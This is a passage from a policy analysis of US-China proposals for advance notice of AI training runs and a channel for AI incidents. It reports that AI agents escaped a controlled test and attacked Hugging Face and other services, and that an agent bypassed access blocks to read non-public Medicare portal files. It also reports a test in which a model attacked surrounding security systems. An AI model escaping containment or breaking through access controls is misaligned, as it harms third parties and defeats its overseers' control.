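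Advance notice would probably not have prevented the confusion. At 40% of peak speed, 2.788 million chip-hours deliver about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than half of 10^25, the lower of the usual compute thresholds, so DeepSeek would have had nothing to report. With a lower threshold, the notice would have described a fairly small run, and American analysts might have ignored it. They would have needed to know how good the model was and what DeepSeek had spent in total.

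DeepSeek's publicity about its low cost impressed customers and engineers, but it also, perhaps unintentionally, gave American officials a reason to ask how a company with restricted access to advanced chips had achieved it.

### OpenAI's public pause and restart

OpenAI came closer to voluntary notice in the summer of 2026. In July its models broke out of a controlled test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company then paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its "largest planned frontier RL run" remained on hold while smaller training continued. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) disclosed that a large run had restarted on 28 August.

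| Part of a notice | What OpenAI disclosed about the run |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Larger held-back runs were for future versions of Astra |
| Start | 28 August, disclosed four days later |
| End | Nothing |
| Place | Nothing |
| Size | "Largest planned", without a figure |

In four days, 100,000 chips can pass 10^25 FLOP. Anyone relying on the announcement would have learned of the restart after a warning would have been most useful. OpenAI also left it unclear whether the run had begun before the pause. In August it called the run "planned", but in September it wrote of restarting a run it had "previously paused". A standard form with a field for the start date would have made this clear.

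If it happened as described, the pause was a more convincing message than a promise would have been. OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", which a company that only cared about winning a race would be reluctant to accept. But outsiders could not confirm that the chips had stopped training, and OpenAI could have used them for other research during the pause.

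OpenAI had other audiences in mind, such as customers and regulators who might worry about the July attack. In the same announcements, it said that Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Investors might welcome that as evidence of a lead, but a Chinese analyst would learn that an American company had a powerful new tool for cyberattacks and had just resumed a very large run to improve on it.

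Companies can also withdraw their promises faster than states can. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it rolled back this commitment in a February 2026 policy update, according to Axios. By contrast, the United States and Russia must give 12 months' notice before leaving their 1989 agreement on strategic exercises.

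### Attacks that nobody ordered

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their ability to attack computer systems. The attack was not an act of state, and no manager at OpenAI had ordered it. The agents also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe the attackers as a swarm of 700 agents.

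OpenAI later built a simulated version of the hardest tasks, with bait to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went for the bait in 56% of the tests run without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. These results apply only to artificial conditions, but publishing them has a diplomatic use. Shoker and colleagues argue that people are more likely to believe a developer that blames an accident on a weakness it has already disclosed.

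A second incident took much longer to come to light. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending as part of a test. The agent got around access blocks on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses government emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed.

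| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach by this date, after reviewing past activity | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Government cybersecurity staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
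| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute hear of the breach | 92 |

Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* dates the breach to 18 June, the date in California, which explains the extra day in the usual figure. OpenAI said it spent the four weeks between discovering the breach and sending its email "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. For the first 54 days, the company apparently did not know what its agent had done, so it could not have told anybody.

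The Australian government also lost time because its staff checked the inbox once a day and the news then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. States have done better when they prepared for urgent messages. Hastings-Woodhouse describes an American system for critical intelligence, set up in 1959, that within a year cut the average time for reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

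An official at the Australian agency also wanted secrecy. When OpenAI began publishing similar incidents in September, the official planned to ask it not to disclose the Medicare breach without mutual agreement. A victim may want time to repair its systems before other attackers learn of the weakness, and a minister may want to announce the breach himself.

A company that announced its tests of AI agents in advance might still have left out the one that led to the Australian breach. That test involved research on medical spending, which sounds harmless, and no sensible notification form would have covered it.

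### Whom a rival holds responsible

Australia, an American ally, blamed OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised the matter with the company's head, Sam Altman. A government taskforce began to examine whether anyone had committed a crime. FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* reports that AI agents had also entered sites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. This made it even less plausible that Washington was behind the agents.

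Between the United States and China, governments are much more easily blamed for what companies do. In April 2026 the White House complained of large campaigns to copy American models, which Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes as an accusation against China. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and said they had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker charge than saying the government had ordered it. But the same day Treasury Secretary Bessent said that "the Chinese distill our models", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), without distinguishing the companies from the country.

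The Chinese government's response did not clarify the distinction between developers and states. Four of the companies did not immediately respond to a request for comment, but the Commerce Ministry and the Foreign Ministry rejected the accusation, and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Its spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused the U.S. government of sending security agencies to defend private commercial interests, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026).

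The ministry had a point about double standards. Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. That is a commercial dispute when both companies are American, but the NSA gets involved when a Chinese company does something similar. The American agencies would answer that the Chinese companies worked on a far larger scale and used hidden routes to get around access restrictions. That may be true, but a rival's nationality still affects how officials interpret its conduct.

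China could apply the same reasoning to the United States. If an OpenAI agent broke into a Chinese hospital, officials in Beijing could recall that the White House knew of the company's plans for Astra in August and conclude that it knew about the agent too. When a company tells its government more, the government has a harder time denying that it knew about an accident.

Governments have a reason to avoid passing on companies' notices of training runs. A foreign ministry that announces a company's run vouches for the description, and if the company lied, the rival will suspect the state. The ministry could label the notice as the company's own statement, which would limit the embarrassment but also give the rival less reason to believe the notice.

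### Whether states are taking over

The difference between companies and states may be shrinking. American developers already let a federal centre test models before release. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that equals or exceeds people at every mental task. Companies may also need the state's help to stop determined governments from stealing their models' parameters, according to a RAND finding cited by Hastings-Woodhouse. In China, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day the company released R1. A June report quoted by The Washington Times (2026) treats seven Chinese developers as suppliers of systems that the Communist Party can use directly.

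A government that ran the largest AI projects itself would decide when to train, so it could hardly claim not to know about a training run. Hastings-Woodhouse considers such a project for the United States without taking a position on whether it is likely or desirable. In that project, technical staff would report to the leadership at fixed intervals, such as every quarter, after each set increase in compute, adjusted for better algorithms, and whenever a model showed certain dangerous abilities. A government with that information could easily send accurate notices.

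Rivals might also find notice of a secret government run more frightening than notice of a commercial one. They can consider an innocent explanation for a commercial run, but a secret government run looks like a weapons programme.

Neither government currently runs the leading projects, but both are close enough to the projects that a rival could hold them responsible. This may be the worst arrangement for advance notice, since a rival can blame a government for a run that the government learned about too late to announce. Closer contact between officials and developers would help only if it gave governments reliable information before runs began. According to Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, the US proposal for alerts about AI incidents has a similar weakness because it does not involve the private sector.

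## Proposals and talks between states on AI notification

The American and Chinese governments have discussed the dangers of AI since 2023, and researchers have proposed measures that would go much further than anything the two governments have agreed to. Most of these proposals concern accidents or finished models, and only a few would require a state to announce a training run before it starts.

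### What researchers have proposed

The workshop that OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab hosted in 2023 brought together people from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society. Its proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, list the measures that participants thought would apply directly to large general-purpose models:

- crisis hotlines
- sharing of information about incidents
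- published descriptions of a model and its risks
- watermarks and other ways to trace AI-generated content
- joint attempts to find a model's weaknesses, and table-top exercises
- sharing of datasets and safety tests

Advance notice of training runs is not among them, although the proceedings mention foreign observers at military exercises as a precedent. The proceedings also argue that research on making models safer is partly separate from research on making them more capable, so rivals can share safety work without helping each other build stronger models. This may explain the omission, because the date and size of a training run are mostly information about capability.

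Ioana Puscas's 2024 study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has the same main title, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*. She found that states with very different views on a treaty about autonomous weapons supported confidence-building measures, but had hardly discussed with one another what measures for AI should contain or who should take part. She drew up a list of tentative ideas and asked a group of governments for their reactions. The list is meant to prompt discussion and is not a draft rule on training runs, and UNIDIR does not necessarily endorse the ideas in it.

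Puscas also argues that rivals have to develop the procedures jointly. She cites the measures for cyberspace that OSCE members agreed on in 2013. The members recognised that they might misunderstand each other without shared terms, so they decided to exchange lists of the words each country used.

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, goes much further. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit training by its compute:

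| Compute of the run | Rule | Time to reach the upper limit with 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | About 4 minutes |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The coalition must approve and monitor the run | About 7 hours |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban | No run allowed |

(The times assume 40% use.)

The MIRI draft involves advance notice, since a developer must describe a run beforehand to get approval. But the coalition could refuse, so the notice is really an application for a licence. The approval rule also covers only runs far smaller than those that might alarm a rival today. A run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would be 300 times the limit.

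The coalition would also ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, together outside monitored sites. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and almost five years to reach 10^24, so a developer would gain little by hiding a single group of that size. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and that new methods of developing AI could make the agreement less effective.

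Daley imagines an agreement closer to the military model. It would require both countries to declare large training runs but would not limit those runs. No government is known to have proposed anything like it.

### The first talks and their collapse

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold formal AI talks when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Their officials held the talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Afterwards, the US National Security Council said its envoys had raised "the misuse of AI" by China and others, and called the discussions "candid and constructive"; the Chinese government said its representatives had protested against American "restrictions and pressure" on Chinese AI (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*).

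The Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to four attendees cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally saw any American initiative to limit a capability as "a trap".

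Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also describes the meeting as a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to regard the dialogue as part of a wider effort to stabilise relations, much like earlier climate talks, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. If China saw a notice scheme the same way, it could suspend notices in protest, as it suspended the climate talks in August 2022 over an American politician's visit to Taiwan. Analysts would then have to work out whether missing notices were a protest or a sign that China was hiding something.

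In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new dialogue began, counts this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Los Angeles Times describes it more broadly, as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which would also cover warning systems and communications. Under either description, the agreement does not require the two governments to notify each other of anything.

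Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results of the talks as modest. The Geneva channel lapsed after Trump returned to office. Sullivan says that he urged the incoming officials to continue the dialogue, but that they didn't seem particularly interested.

They changed their minds in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed officials in both capitals. Shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, a senior American official said the White House wanted a communication channel on AI but that its form was "yet to be determined". During the visit, Bessent announced a protocol of best practices to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*,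 2026). Beijing confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026).

Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks on AI. Misuse by third parties was an easy topic for resuming talks because neither government had to explain what its own developers were doing.

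### The agreement of September 2026

On 20 September, a few days before Xi's visit to Washington, the two trade delegations met at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a mutual notification system. It would cover potential AI "incidents" or situations that threaten national security, according to LB.ua. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive.

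The word "situations" could in theory include a planned training run. But the sender would then have to describe a run by one of its own companies as a threat to national security, even though the notice is meant to reassure.

The leaders' agreement, which the governments published on 25 and 26 September, sets up a communication channel only for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the White House as announcing a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and the Chinese State Council as announcing one for "AI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said that the leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but the Chinese text does not use it. Both governments' texts and Xinhua's short official bulletin, *Urgent* (2026),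 also announce a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. None of the three mentions training runs or any other planned activity.

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the governments also announced an agreement the same day to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces and communicating during them. The Chinese statement gave few details, and a memorandum between armed forces would not naturally cover notice of a private company's training run.

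China's Commerce Ministry said on 28 September that He Lifeng and Scott Bessent lead the AI dialogue as part of their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The ministry said that they had already held the first session and would hold the next before the end of November. This arrangement helps because the same officials meet often and report directly to their leaders, but a quarrel over tariffs or chips could hold up talks on AI accidents.

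### November 2026

Bessent described the American plans on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the agreed channel would let each government warn the other directly when something serious happened. He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. A government could share these practices without revealing that a particular model existed. He added that "we should harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, according to The Straits Times.

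Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and for lasting human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for what Xi called a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Bessent told CNBC the next day that no major military operation should start without human involvement, Reuters reported. That would extend the Lima understanding from nuclear weapons to major military action in general, but Xi's remarks on human control, as Xinhua reported them, don't mention military decisions.

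It is unclear whether the promised November round of the dialogue took place. The leaders discussed AI, and Bessent had said in his speech that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. But neither the Chinese account nor Bessent's interview mentions a separate session or the opening of the incident channel. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough and said that, just after the summit, the United States had not yet published its own account. By 21 November, neither government was known to have announced that the channel was working. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

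### Trigger, staffing and response

Before Shenzhen the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the agreement defines an "incident" and "who sits at each end" of the line, in comments that The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes. The published texts answer neither question. Experts who spoke to VOA for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought of an AI agent that gets into computer systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought of serious physical or economic harm, for example an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. These triggers, and the one in the American proposal of 20 September, would give different results:

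| Event | Unauthorised access by an agent | Serious physical or economic harm | Threat to national security |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent reads private files on a foreign health portal | Yes | Probably not | Unclear |
| An agent accidentally shuts down a foreign hospital | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| A thief copies the parameters of a powerful model | Not if the thief is human | Perhaps later | Probably |
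| A developer starts a record training run as planned | No | No | Only if its own government calls the run a threat |

Harm is the easiest of the three to recognise, but a government that waits for it will send its message late. Unauthorised access gives an earlier warning and would have covered the OpenAI agent in Australia. It might also produce many messages about trivial cases, so the governments would need to agree on how serious a case must be. A sensible first step would be to exchange definitions, as OSCE members agreed to do for cyberspace, particularly if the two governments use different names for the technology.

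Staffing is just as unsettled. Triolo expects the channel to need technical staff, perhaps from existing AI safety institutes. He also thinks both countries first need domestic rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents. Without them, the channel's duty officers could have nothing to pass on. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, wants news of any incident that affects nuclear command and control to reach both leaders quickly.

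Nobody has said what the receiver should do with a message. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, welcomed the idea of a hotline but said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A sender could call an intrusion an accident whether or not it was one, but it could support the claim by handing over the agent's logs, naming the systems the agent entered, and shutting it down while the receiver watched its own network for the effect. The receiver could promise to ask questions for a set period before retaliating. No published text includes such commitments, or even a deadline for a reply.

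### What holds the two governments back

Trump has said contradictory things about cooperation. Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is". In Shenzhen he told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed any global regulation that could control or restrain the technology, Interfax-Ukraine reported. A day later he said the United States and China could set up safeguards together, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins", as quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

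Chan thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead makes it easier for Trump to approve talks. That is plausible for talks about incidents, because a leader loses little by admitting an accident, but less so for talks about training runs, which produce the lead Trump wants to protect. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be near the most that current relations allow. He pointed out that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

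Chinese officials have their own objections. They raised export controls in Geneva in 2024, and the dispute has since worsened. On 16 November 2026, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in September that China was ready to continue the dialogue with the United States, but he also wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China might therefore resist a permanent rule that only Washington and Beijing had written.

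The chip dispute is probably the largest practical obstacle to getting advance notice of Chinese training runs. A notice that gave the number and type of chips would show American officials how well their export controls were working, and perhaps which supplier had got around them. Chinese officials would therefore have good reason to see a request for these details as a trap.

### A sample notice

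No government is known to have drafted a form for announcing a training run. The example below uses an imaginary American run planned to use 100,000 H100s for twelve weeks and total about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP. The US government sends the notice on 18 January, 42 days before the earliest possible start, the notice period in the Vienna Document.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Operator | Company A, a private developer. The company supplied this information, and the government has not checked it. |
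| Place | One data centre in the southern United States |
| Start and end | Starts between 1 and 7 March, ends by 30 May |
| Compute range | 2 × 10^26 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning |
| Purpose | General-purpose model for sale to businesses and the public. Planned release within nine months. No government ordered the run or is paying for it. |
| Contact | A government duty office that answers at any hour, with a technical officer on call |
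| Follow-up questions | Up to five. The sender confirms receipt within 48 hours and answers within ten days. |

Each field has a military precedent, and each would cost the sender something:

| Field | What the receiver learns | What the sender gives away | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Whether a company or a state body is in charge | Little for a famous company, a lot for a secret project | States taking part and level of command, Stockholm 1986 |
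| Place | Where to expect more activity | Help for spies and saboteurs | Broad ocean area for submarine launches, US–Soviet agreement of 1988 |
| Start and end | When activity is normal, and when to ask why it continues | A clue to when a competing product will appear | Dates of each phase, Stockholm 1986; four-day launch window, 1988 |
| Compute range | Whether the run is routine or close to a record | The size of the developer's investment | Numbers of troops and tanks, Stockholm 1986 |
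| Purpose | An explanation that it can test only later, and only in part | Product plans | General purpose of an exercise, Stockholm 1986 |
| Contact | Whom to call about a suspicious event | Almost nothing | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1988 |
| Follow-up questions | Details that it considers important | The answers | Duty to explain unusual activity within 48 hours, Vienna Document |

The form leaves out the number and type of chips because of the dispute over export controls, but the receiver can still roughly check the notice. To perform between 2 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^26 FLOP in twelve weeks, a developer needs the equivalent of 69,000 to 138,000 H100s at 40% utilization. At 1.4 kW per chip, these chips would draw about 100 to 190 MW. If satellite images show no site of that size in the region, the receiver can start by asking about the discrepancy. If the region has a 500 MW site, the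 notice is plausible but doesn't account for most of the site's capacity.

Disclosing the location of a training run is harder for China than for the United States. A Chinese developer that named a rented data centre in a third country would tell American officials which contract to block. The governments could agree not to use notices to enforce export controls, but China would have no way to check whether American officials had learned of a contract from a notice or from another source. Naming a broader area, such as "Southeast Asia", would protect the developer better but make the notice nearly impossible to verify, so China might prefer to begin with runs on its own territory.

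A compute range whose upper end is twice its lower end gives the receiver a fair idea of the run's scale without revealing the developer's exact budget. The end date makes it harder to cheat on the range. With the chips in the example, the developer would have to train for about a month longer than planned to pass 4 × 10^26 FLOP. But it could add chips instead, so the sender would have to promise to correct the notice before the run went past the top of the range or the end date. Without that rule, a developer could announce a modest run and secretly expand it to a record size.

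The stated purpose is the least reliable entry, so the sample includes a planned release, which the receiver can later check. If the company has released nothing by the end of the year, the receiver can ask why. One missing release would prove little, because developers delay models for harmless reasons, such as failed safety tests. Several in a row from the same company would be more worrying. The statement that no government ordered the run doesn't rule out military use, because the company might still sell the finished model to the Pentagon.

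Follow-up questions need limits on both sides. Questions about dates, power use and safety tests seem fair, whereas questions about training methods would look like spying. By asking, the receiver also reveals to the sender what the receiver's intelligence services have failed to find out. Analysts may therefore prefer to ask nothing, and officials should not take their silence as satisfaction.

Once the incident channel works, it could also carry such a form, just as the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers carry several kinds of messages. The governments would have to mark the form clearly as routine and send a few test notices first. Otherwise, a duty officer trained only for accidents might mistake a notice about a very large American model for an accident report and escalate it unnecessarily.
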